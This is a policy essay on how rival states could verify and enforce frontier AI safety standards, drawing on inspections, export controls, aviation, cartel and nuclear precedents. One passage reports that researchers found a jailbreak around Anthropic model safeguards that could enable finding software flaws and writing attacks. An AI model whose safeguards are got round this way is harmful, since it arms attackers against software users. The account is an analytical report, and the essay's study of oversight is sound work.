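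Suppose the United States and China have agreed that no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it passes certain tests along the way, and Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre. They could start by counting the chips and checking their identifiers against a registry. This would show how much computation the site can perform, which is useful for verification but also gives China information about American capacity. Measurements of power and network traffic would show how busy the chips are, and perhaps something about how the developer makes its training efficient. To confirm what the chips computed, the inspectors would want to repeat part of the training, for which they need the developer's most valuable secrets: the weights, the data and the code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025)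 adds that inspectors could learn about the site's security systems and the vulnerabilities of its hardware.

The two governments could restrict the visit. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed observation flights only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure for repeating part of the training, so that the verifier sees the result of the comparison without taking the model home. They list building these clusters as an open challenge. Until such equipment exists, the United States could probably tolerate a visit limited to counting chips, but that visit could not show what the chips had been used for.

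### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals are more likely to trust verification equipment if they helped to develop it, but joint research carries risks of its own. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of technical AI safety by asking whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide
- help a rival's capabilities more than one's own
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in national infrastructure
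- give a rival opportunities to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They rated shared infrastructure and evaluations as more challenging than researching verification or writing shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents.

Verification research did well because it mostly concerns how to confirm claims a developer has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computation a training run used probably does nothing to improve the model. One side could still hide a way to fake compliance in these methods. The researchers suggest reducing that risk by developing the methods in the open and paying people who find flaws. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know, although states and companies sometimes shape them to their own advantage.

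Infrastructure is riskier because computing power and software for safety research can also be used to build stronger models. Evaluations can require testers to draw out a model's best performance on dangerous tasks, and the techniques for doing so may also improve a rival's models. A test of cyberattack capability may also reveal sensitive information. This is a problem for a shared safety standard because the tests that matter most for safety are among the hardest to develop with a rival. The study identifies safer areas, such as general testing software and evaluations of a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

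The ranking is a qualitative judgement, and the researchers did not try to decide which areas are most suitable or to weigh the benefits of each. It also concerns joint research, and the United States and China could safely design an inspection device together but still refuse to let each other install it.

### Two proposed verification arrangements

Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a development project led by the United States and its allies. The first three would do most of the verification. Scholefield and colleagues propose a single conditional AI safety treaty, under which a model's development could be paused if AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable.

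| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Probably the United States and its allies, without China | Must include the United States and China |
| **Chips** | Registry, record of each chip's holders, random audits, later location checks | Reports of sales and purchases, customs and financial data, tracking hardware if research succeeds |
| **Data centres** | Anonymised usage reports and remote monitoring, later inspections of the largest clusters | Remote sensing, energy monitoring, routine inspections and inspections on suspicion |
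| **Models** | Independent tests, eventually during training as well as before release | Tests by public bodies during development, with access to the model's internals |
| **Inspectors** | National regulators and the international agency | Possibly an international institution |

Belfield would introduce the checks gradually, starting with whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and ending with inspections. The IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections. The conditional treaty includes inspections, but Scholefield and colleagues rank them as less feasible than remote sensing, and remote sensing as less feasible than customs and financial intelligence. They rank hardware-based methods last. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now in the sense that the technology exists, but a government may still refuse to admit the inspectors.

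Leaving China out would make Belfield's arrangement easier to agree on, since allies have less to fear from each other's inspectors. But members would then have only outside evidence, such as chip sales and satellite images, about the developers they trust least. Scholefield and colleagues include China in their treaty, so they have to deal with the problem of secrecy. If each country's institute tests only its own developers' models, the treaty protects the developers' secrets, but China and the United States each have to believe the findings of the other's institute.

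### Which standards rivals can check now

Rivals can most easily verify rules about what developers do in public. Anyone can check whether a company has published its safety policy or released a model's weights, and whether an open-weight model passes an agreed test. Very large data centres are also fairly easy to find, so a limit on their number or size would be easier to verify than a limit on what happens inside them.

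Rivals can partly verify a cap on training computation if it is high enough that reaching it requires a large site. Chip records and satellites could give some warning of undeclared capacity. Confirming that a declared site stays under the cap would currently require intrusive inspections or an order to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, but it would stop all the permitted work at the site.

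Rivals cannot yet reliably verify small training runs, the security of closed models' weights or how a company uses its models internally. They also cannot reliably verify that a developer is reporting incidents as required, because a missing report could mean that nothing happened or that the developer kept quiet. Limits on research may be even harder to verify, since an algorithm leaves less physical evidence than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but cautions that some are not ready to use and others may be undesirable.

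## Enforcement by one dominant state

Inspectors and sensors can reveal a breach, but someone still has to respond to it. According to hegemonic stability theory, a single dominant state can do this most dependably. In one version of the theory, the dominant state takes on the burden of maintaining international order, and in the other it imposes order on other states. The two versions imply different things about what the United States would do with a safety standard for frontier AI.

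### The state that pays and the state that imposes

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger developed the first version in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain had done so before the First World War but no longer could, and the United States could but chose not to. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, gone on lending abroad in bad times and supplied cash during banking panics. Quah describes how the United States took on this role after 1945 and also acted as the world's chief security officer. It did not need to act constantly, because the expectation that it would step in during a crisis had a calming effect.

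Stephen Krasner argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) that a dominant economy gains from open trade but some weaker countries may not, so the dominant state has to persuade or force them to open up. It can offer access to its large market, withhold aid or undercut a reluctant country's exports in other markets. Krasner found that this theory fitted only about half of the periods he examined since 1820. Trade opened up under British dominance in the middle of the nineteenth century and under American dominance after 1945. But it also became more open between 1900 and 1913, while Britain's lead was shrinking, and it closed between the wars, when the United States already had the largest economy. Krasner suggested that states keep their old policies until a crisis forces them to change.

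In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin extended the argument to international order as a whole. The winner of a major war writes rules that serve its interests. Other states accept them partly because they cannot resist and partly because they get something in return, such as protection. Over time the order becomes more expensive to defend, technology spreads to other states, and one of them grows strong enough to demand different rules.

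In Kindleberger's version of hegemonic stability theory, the hegemon bears the burden of maintaining order and smaller states benefit, so they suffer when it declines. In Krasner's and Gilpin's versions, the hegemon can make smaller states contribute and can choose rules that favour itself, so some of them may welcome its decline.

If the United States acted as the kind of stabiliser Kindleberger described, it would hold American AI developers to a demanding standard even while foreign rivals ignored it, and would share its testing tools with other countries. If it acted as the kind of hegemon Krasner or Gilpin described, it would use access to American chips and customers to make foreign developers follow rules that suited American ones. Evidence that the United States can hurt foreign developers therefore does not show that it would make sacrifices for other countries' safety.

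### Why a hegemon may stop paying

Kindleberger largely took the hegemon's goodwill for granted. Quah argues that this apparent goodwill depends on the hegemon's costs and benefits, and that the hegemon withdraws it when those change. The United States produced roughly half of the world's output when governments designed the postwar economic system at Bretton Woods in 1944. Its share had fallen to around 30% by the 1970s and is now 26%. The cost of maintaining order grows with the world economy, while a country with a smaller share of that economy receives less of the benefit.

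Quah combines this with the economist Adam Posen's comparison of the postwar United States to an insurance company. The United States guaranteed other countries' security, kept shipping routes open and supported the financial system. In return it collected premiums, including foreign capital and talent, the advantages of issuing the world's main reserve currency, and influence over international rules. Posen says that under President Trump it has changed from an insurer into an extractor, using the same power to take what it can.

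A hypothetical example shows how a smaller share could cause such a switch. Suppose an order is worth 100 to the world and costs the hegemon 30 to maintain. The hegemon receives benefits in proportion to its share of the world economy, plus premiums worth 10. With half of the world economy, it gains 50 + 10 − 30 = 30. With 26%, it gains only 6. If it could instead gain 8 by threatening other countries without maintaining the order, it would prefer to do that at 26% but not at 50%.

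But a falling share cannot explain the timing. By Quah's figures, most of the fall had happened by the 1970s, and the United States kept supporting the system for decades afterward. Quah also blames domestic politics, particularly in American communities that lost jobs to Chinese competition, which fits the timing better. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs on nearly 200 countries, which Quah takes as evidence that it was acting against the whole trading system, not only China.

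National output is also a poor guide to what the United States would gain from an AI standard. The gain depends on how much the country could lose to attacks and accidents, which may be more than 26% of the world total. But since American companies build the strongest models, the United States would also bear much of the burden of holding them back.

A defender of the theory could reply that Quah's objection applies only to Kindleberger's version, since a hegemon need not be benevolent to enforce rules that benefit it. But such rules may last only as long as they benefit the hegemon, and they give other states a reason to depend on it less. Quah notes that parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America saw even the early postwar order as imposed, with rules that favoured the states that wrote them.

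Another objection is that order can outlast the hegemon. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states keep using existing institutions because these make it easier to negotiate and to find out who is cheating. The usual reply is that a hegemon had to create those institutions. Small groups of states can sometimes create them without one if each member gains enough. But no established institution has the power to enforce a frontier AI standard, so Keohane's argument is more useful for explaining how such an institution might survive than how it might begin.

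### How one market enforces aviation safety rules

In civil aviation, one country with a large market has enforced a rule that countries had already agreed on. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which adopts minimum safety standards. Each country is responsible for supervising its own airlines. ICAO cannot fine a country or ground its aircraft. But countries have to recognise one another's licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, which gives a country grounds to turn away airlines whose government does not supervise them properly.

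In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. American officials began to look more closely at how foreign governments supervised airlines that flew to the United States. In August 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, which works as follows:

1. An airline flies to the United States, or wants to.
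2. The FAA assesses the airline's national regulator, rather than the airline itself. It checks whether the country's laws, inspectors, licensing and supervision meet ICAO's standards.
3. The FAA discusses any shortcomings with the country's government, which can try to correct them.
4. If serious problems remain, the FAA places the country in Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing American flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones or carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers. Airlines that do not yet fly to the United States cannot start.
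5. Once the country has corrected the problems, the FAA returns it to Category 1 and lifts the restrictions.

On its early visits, the FAA found that about two thirds of the countries did not fully meet ICAO's standards. Common problems included inadequate laws and too few trained inspectors. Some governments have made substantial changes to avoid or escape Category 2. India approved 75 additional inspectors shortly before the FAA downgraded it in January 2014, and regained Category 1 in April 2015 after further corrections. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and changed its aviation law before regaining Category 1.

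Other enforcers followed. ICAO began compulsory audits of its members' safety supervision in 1999, and the European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. An airline from a country with poor safety supervision now risks losing access to two of the world's largest markets.

The programme's effect on accidents is harder to establish than its effect on regulators. Most countries in either category have no fatal airline crash in most years. A country that fails its assessment may also have older aircraft or worse airports, so a higher accident rate among Category 2 countries would not show that the penalty improves safety. Comparing accident rates before and after 1992 doesn't isolate the programme's effect either, because aircraft, pilot training and navigation also improved.

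Several conditions made this kind of enforcement possible. Countries had already agreed on the standards, so the FAA could say it was applying ICAO's rules rather than American ones. An aircraft has to land at an American airport to reach American customers, which makes the restriction easy to apply. The United States loses little by imposing it, and American airlines may benefit when a foreign competitor cannot add flights. Countries that fell short of the standards often lacked inspectors or adequate laws, and they had little to gain from unsafe airlines.

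The United States paid for the assessments, as the hegemon in Kindleberger's theory would, and used its market to pressure others, as the hegemon in Krasner's would. But American airlines also had to meet ICAO's standards, and most already did. Frontier AI has no agreed minimum standard, and the companies that would have to give something up first under such a standard are largely American.

### Chips and cloud services

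Export controls on chips are the United States' strongest means of pressuring Chinese developers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. They now also need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

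This amounts to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take that many chips more than ten years. The threshold therefore covers data centres far smaller than a developer would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A company could still try to spread its work over several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

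The rule also puts pressure on third countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The department could impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosures could help verify compliance with a future standard, though the American rule has a different purpose.

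Cloud services are harder to control directly. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. The November rule avoids the problem by controlling the chips that go into foreign data centres, so it doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips already inside the United States.

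Export controls also do not cover chips that Chinese companies already have, chips made in China, or better algorithms. American chip makers lose sales, while exporters and data centre operators have to find out who owns their customers. Governments in the five added countries may also look for suppliers that do not impose American conditions.

The current controls would do little to enforce a safety standard, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters rather than how it tests its models. A penalty deters a breach only if a party can avoid it by complying. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would still need a licence, so the controls give it no reason to take the tests. The Commerce Department reviews applications for these data centres case by case and could in principle favour developers that meet an agreed standard, but that would mean selling computing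 power to companies whose progress the United States is trying to slow.

### Access to the American market

A market-access sanction would be closer to the aviation programme. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit frontier models to an American-led standards body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that testing would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The proposal covers foreign and American models, both open and closed, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

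A condition on deployment would reach American developers, who depend heavily on American customers, and any foreign developer that does business in the United States. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home. Quah's trade figures are evidence that this kind of pressure has weakened in general. The United States accounted for 11% of world trade in 2024 and bought 16% of China's exports, down from a peak of more than 20%. But these figures cover all trade, and American customers may matter more or less than that to an AI company.

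Open-weight models are the biggest gap in this kind of enforcement. An airline has to bring its aircraft to the United States, but an American company can download a Chinese model's weights and run them on its own computers. The government could forbid American companies to host or use a model that had failed the test. It would then have to police many users instead of one developer, and companies that obeyed might lose a cheap model while criminals kept using it.

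Closing the market also costs less if other large markets do the same, because a developer then has fewer other customers. But Nguyen and her co-authors expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. The FAA avoided much of this problem because its standards came from an organisation the other countries already belonged to.

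### Access to American models

The United States used its most direct form of control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of its newest models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and a more limited release. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

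According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. This could have let users use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes its statement that the government had provided only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a method that defeats some safeguards in some cases.

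On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This exemption did not cover Fable 5. Meanwhile, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers.

Mayer Brown thinks several parts of the government's case are new. The department treated a model itself as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from every country. If the courts reject this reasoning, the government may need new legislation to use the same power again.

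The order took effect almost immediately and affected users worldwide, which no international body could have achieved so quickly. But it could reach only models that an American company controlled, so it did nothing about Chinese models. Nor could the government have switched off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. American customers also lost access, including companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products.

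A longer-term drawback is that foreign customers and governments have more reason to avoid depending on American models. The government did not announce a pass-or-fail test beforehand and, according to Anthropic, gave few details of its concerns. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. LBC reported that the dispute had been easing and did not present it as the cause of the order. Even so, a foreign government could reasonably worry that Washington might use the same power for reasons unrelated to safety.

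Of the four parts of a working standard, the United States supplied a powerful consequence but no agreed rule or published test. Companies are much less able to adapt to an order issued without warning than to a standard whose requirements they know, and other states have little reason to copy such an order.

### The proposal for an American-led coalition

On 17 June, five days after the order, G7 leaders met AI executives in Evian, France. Hassabis called for an American-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community". Amodei urged governments not to split into different systems of rules, and Altman told them not to hand their responsibilities to AI companies like his.

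In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that the companies' proposal mainly solved their own problem of following different rules in different countries. He said governments should accept it only if public authorities and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable, because standards with voluntary compliance would be no more than suggestions.

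Wheeler gives two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that do not comply risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. The Basel Committee sets standards for banks, and national regulators enforce them. Central banks founded the committee in 1974, and it tightened its standards after the 2008 financial crisis. Wheeler mistakenly writes that G7 leaders created it after the crisis.

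Both precedents support the idea that an international group can write a rule and leave enforcement to national regulators or markets. Neither depends on the United States alone. But both concern banks and governments that need continued access to other countries' financial systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights may need nothing further from the countries where people use it.

Wheeler does not settle what would happen if the United States itself failed to enforce the standard. A coalition of democracies could close its markets to a Chinese developer, a stronger sanction than the United States could apply alone. Excluding an American developer would be far harder, because European and Asian companies would lose access to some of the strongest models. Wheeler's standards also go beyond preventing dangerous releases and deal largely with competition, such as access to computing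 power and fair treatment of companies that build on the models. If one standard covered both safety and competition, governments that agreed about cyberattacks might still reject it because of its effect on their industries.

### Whether the United States would bind its own companies

The United States has the power to restrict American developers, but it has mostly asked them to cooperate. Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it over concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. He said that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

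The order he signed on 2 June was weaker. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a covered model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

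This arrangement includes a test and a threshold, so it could supply much of what a standard needs. But foreign governments and the public cannot check a classified test, and a developer could decline to take part without breaking any rule.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions nevertheless amount to a licensing system in practice. The order against Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the voluntary framework. Two weeks later, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Companies may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's models. They may therefore comply with a nominally voluntary framework, but they have to guess what the government will object to.

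Later decisions have not turned this informal pressure into a general duty. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that Trump's September order on "super intelligence" imposes no obligations on private companies, and that the accord six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary. The companies set dates for carrying out the accord at a meeting with officials on 3 December but, according to the White House's account to the press, did not agree to penalties for missing them. The government has also opposed some binding domestic rules. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

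The administration's stated aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in December, says American leadership in AI will promote the country's security and "dominance across many domains". In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on keeping that lead, and he has said that AI development cannot be slowed, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A government with this aim may accept tests that catch an obvious danger, but is less likely to accept a delay long enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

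Even the controls on China depend on other political goals. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that several agencies had wanted to add Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation, to a list of companies suspected of smuggling technology to China. A Democratic senator demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning in May. Trump defended the commerce secretary and said relations with China were good. If the government hesitates over one company for diplomatic reasons, other countries cannot be sure it would punish every breach of a safety standard.

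American policy in 2026 therefore looks more like Krasner's or Gilpin's version of hegemony than Kindleberger's. The United States has restricted foreign access to American technology and acted against one of its own companies when officials saw a security threat, but it has not accepted a lasting burden on American developers to make everyone safer. Even the comparison with Krasner and Gilpin is loose, because the United States has not yet tried to make other countries adopt a common safety rule.

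That could change if Congress made some of these duties compulsory. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS. Enacting it would give other governments firmer evidence that the United States was prepared to bind its own companies, although having to report a dangerous model is much less of a burden than having to withhold one.

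## A cartel of great powers

The United States would have less to fear from holding its developers to a safety standard if China did the same. Nearly all the leading developers are in these two countries, so a standard that both governments enforced would cover most frontier models from the start. The two governments would form a great-power cartel, an idea taken from the economics of business cartels, in which rival companies keep an agreement that no court will enforce.

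### How a cartel holds

Companies in a cartel agree to sell less so that they can charge more. Each could earn even more by secretly selling extra at a slightly lower price. Most countries prohibit cartels, so members cannot sue one that cheats. They have to agree on terms, watch for cheating, punish it and keep out new competitors without outside help.

Members of a cartel agree most easily when they are few and alike. A company with low costs wants a larger share of sales than one with high costs, and can hold out for it. Governments writing an AI standard would have the same problem, because many tests would burden one country's developers more than another's.

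In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's success depends largely on how well its members can detect secret price cuts. A company rarely sees its rivals' discounts, so it has to infer them from its own sales. If there are only two sellers, an unexplained loss of customers points to the other one, but if there are ten, it could be any of them, or bad luck. Stigler considered public procurement ideal for cartels because officials open the sealed bids in public, which exposes any member that bid below the agreed price. Similarly, a rival government can test a model whose weights have been published, but a model that its developer uses only internally is harder to check, like a secret discount.

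In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter added that a cartel may have to punish its members even when nobody has cheated. In their model, each company sees the market price but not how much the others sell. The price may drop because a member has sold too much or because customers want less. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, all the members compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. They can work out that nobody had a reason to cheat, but cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

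States would have similar doubts about a safety standard. In the earlier example, countries A and B each get 3 per period if both comply, 1 if both cheat and 5 for cheating alone. Suppose each values a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now. They can detect cheating only through warning signs, such as an unexpectedly capable model, which appear in 60% of the periods in which one country cheats and in 10% of those in which both comply. After a warning sign, both suspend the agreement for a fixed number of periods. A suspension of three periods is slightly too short to deter cheating, but four periods are enough. Neither country then cheats while the agreement is in force, but false alarms still lead them to suspend it for 4 of every 14 periods on average, which lowers their average payoff from 3 to about 2.4. If warning signs appeared in only 30% of the periods with cheating,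 no suspension would be long enough to deter it.

Outsiders can undo a cartel even if its members keep their agreement, because high prices attract companies that never joined. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, and that new competitors and changing market conditions caused them more problems than cheating did. A state outside an AI cartel could similarly attract developers by offering looser rules.

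A cartel that prevented dangerous AI releases could make outsiders safer too, unlike business cartels, which harm their customers. But its members might also use safety to justify keeping competitors out.

### Real, rival and sham standards

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that global regulation is effective only when the great powers agree on it. He measured power mainly by the size of a state's home market, because foreign companies will change their products to keep selling in a large one. By this measure, the United States and the European Union were the great powers of the time. Each preferred rules close to its own, because its companies and voters would bear the cost of switching.

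Drezner's four outcomes depend on whether the great powers agree with each other and how far other states' interests are from theirs.

| | Other states' interests are close to those of a great power | Other states' interests are far from those of the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone adopts | Club standards, which the great powers set among themselves and press on the rest |
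| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards, for which each great power recruits followers | Sham standards, which exist on paper without real monitoring or enforcement |

The money-laundering rules that rich countries back with a blacklist are club standards. Genetically modified food produced rival standards because the United States accepted it, the European Union restricted it, and each looked for allies. Governments tend to settle for sham standards when they want to show concern about a problem but disagree on the solution.

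The theory is useful only if one can tell what the great powers want before seeing what they sign. Otherwise any failed agreement could count as proof that they never agreed. Drezner tried to avoid this by inferring their preferences from their adjustment costs. That is harder for frontier AI, because these costs depend on how dangerous future models will be and which country will lead.

### The Concert of Europe

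The classic great-power cartel formed after the Napoleonic Wars. In November 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to discuss their common interests, and France joined them in 1818. They had no permanent organisation and watched one another through ambassadors and conferences. A power that acted alone risked uniting the other four against it.

The Concert worked well in Belgium. After the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the five powers met in London, recognised Belgium as independent and decided it should be neutral. The Dutch king invaded in August 1831. A French army drove his troops back, and the next year France and Britain forced the Dutch garrison out of Antwerp. France then withdrew its soldiers, which reassured the others that it was not trying to take Belgium. The Belgians and the Dutch had much less say in the settlement than the five powers.

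Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a general right to suppress revolutions in other countries, and Britain rejected it. Even so, no two of the five powers went to war with each other until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Crimean War against Russia.

Robert Jervis argued in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) that such arrangements form only after a large war against a state that tried to dominate the others, because the winners have just worked together and badly want to avoid another war. He counted three cases, and the two that followed the world wars broke down within about a year. The United States and China have no shared experience of this kind with AI. A serious accident might have a similar effect, but only if both governments blamed the technology rather than each other.

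### Nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, both superpowers had reasons to help their allies obtain nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union assisted China's programme until 1959, and the United States proposed a NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany. But each also feared what the other's allies might do with them. After the United States gave up on the fleet, the two governments could write a non-proliferation treaty together.

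On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, while every other member had to forgo them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, members could use civilian nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The superpowers' first draft had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and it became an obligation after other countries at the conference asked for more.

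The superpowers sometimes enforced these limits together. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from both superpowers and several Western governments. It went on to build six weapons in secret and dismantled them around 1990. The United States had more success with South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection and gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure.

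Keeping the technology from outsiders required the cooperation of every country that sold it. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From 1975 the main exporters, including both superpowers, met in London to agree on conditions for sales. The exporters, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published their guidelines in 1978. An exporter that ignored the conditions could take contracts from the others, just as a company gains by undercutting a cartel. France had not signed the treaty, but it joined the group and backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium.

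*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the regime depended on collusion between the superpowers. Either superpower could have undermined the other by supplying or protecting a country that wanted nuclear weapons. When they worked together, neither would help such a country, and most countries had little to gain from seeking the weapons. If this is right, the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended more on the superpowers' power than on the consent of the states that signed it.

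President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Pakistan got around export controls partly through the engineer A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

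How much credit the cartel deserves is uncertain, because many countries had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. But visible failures can make enforcement look weaker than it is. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that a believable threat of sanctions stops many countries from starting a programme, so the countries that do incur sanctions are the least likely to give in.

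India objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. China, which could have joined as a nuclear power, at first dismissed the treaty as a superpower plot and did not join until 1992. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, although India had never signed the treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

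The Non-Proliferation Treaty put no limit on the superpowers' own arsenals, which together kept growing until the mid-1980s. The superpowers could preserve their advantage by restraining other countries. The most important difference is that a frontier AI standard would have to restrain the United States and China themselves, because their developers build the frontier models. In this respect it would be closer to the treaties that limited the superpowers' own missiles, and those treaties took years to negotiate. A narrower agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely and would probably be easier to reach.

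### Bank capital

The first international standard for bank capital began as a deal between two countries. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. After many developing countries stopped repaying their debts in the early 1980s, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital. American banks complained that this would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which held less.

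The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries, was making slow progress. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard of their own. New York and London were the world's leading centres of international banking, so foreign banks might have to meet the standard to keep operating there. The other members then moved quickly, and the committee reached agreement in December 1987 and published the final accord in July 1988.

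The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank with $100 million in ordinary company loans needed $8 million in capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted at half weight and required $4 million, while government bonds from rich countries required none. Japan won the right for its banks to count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

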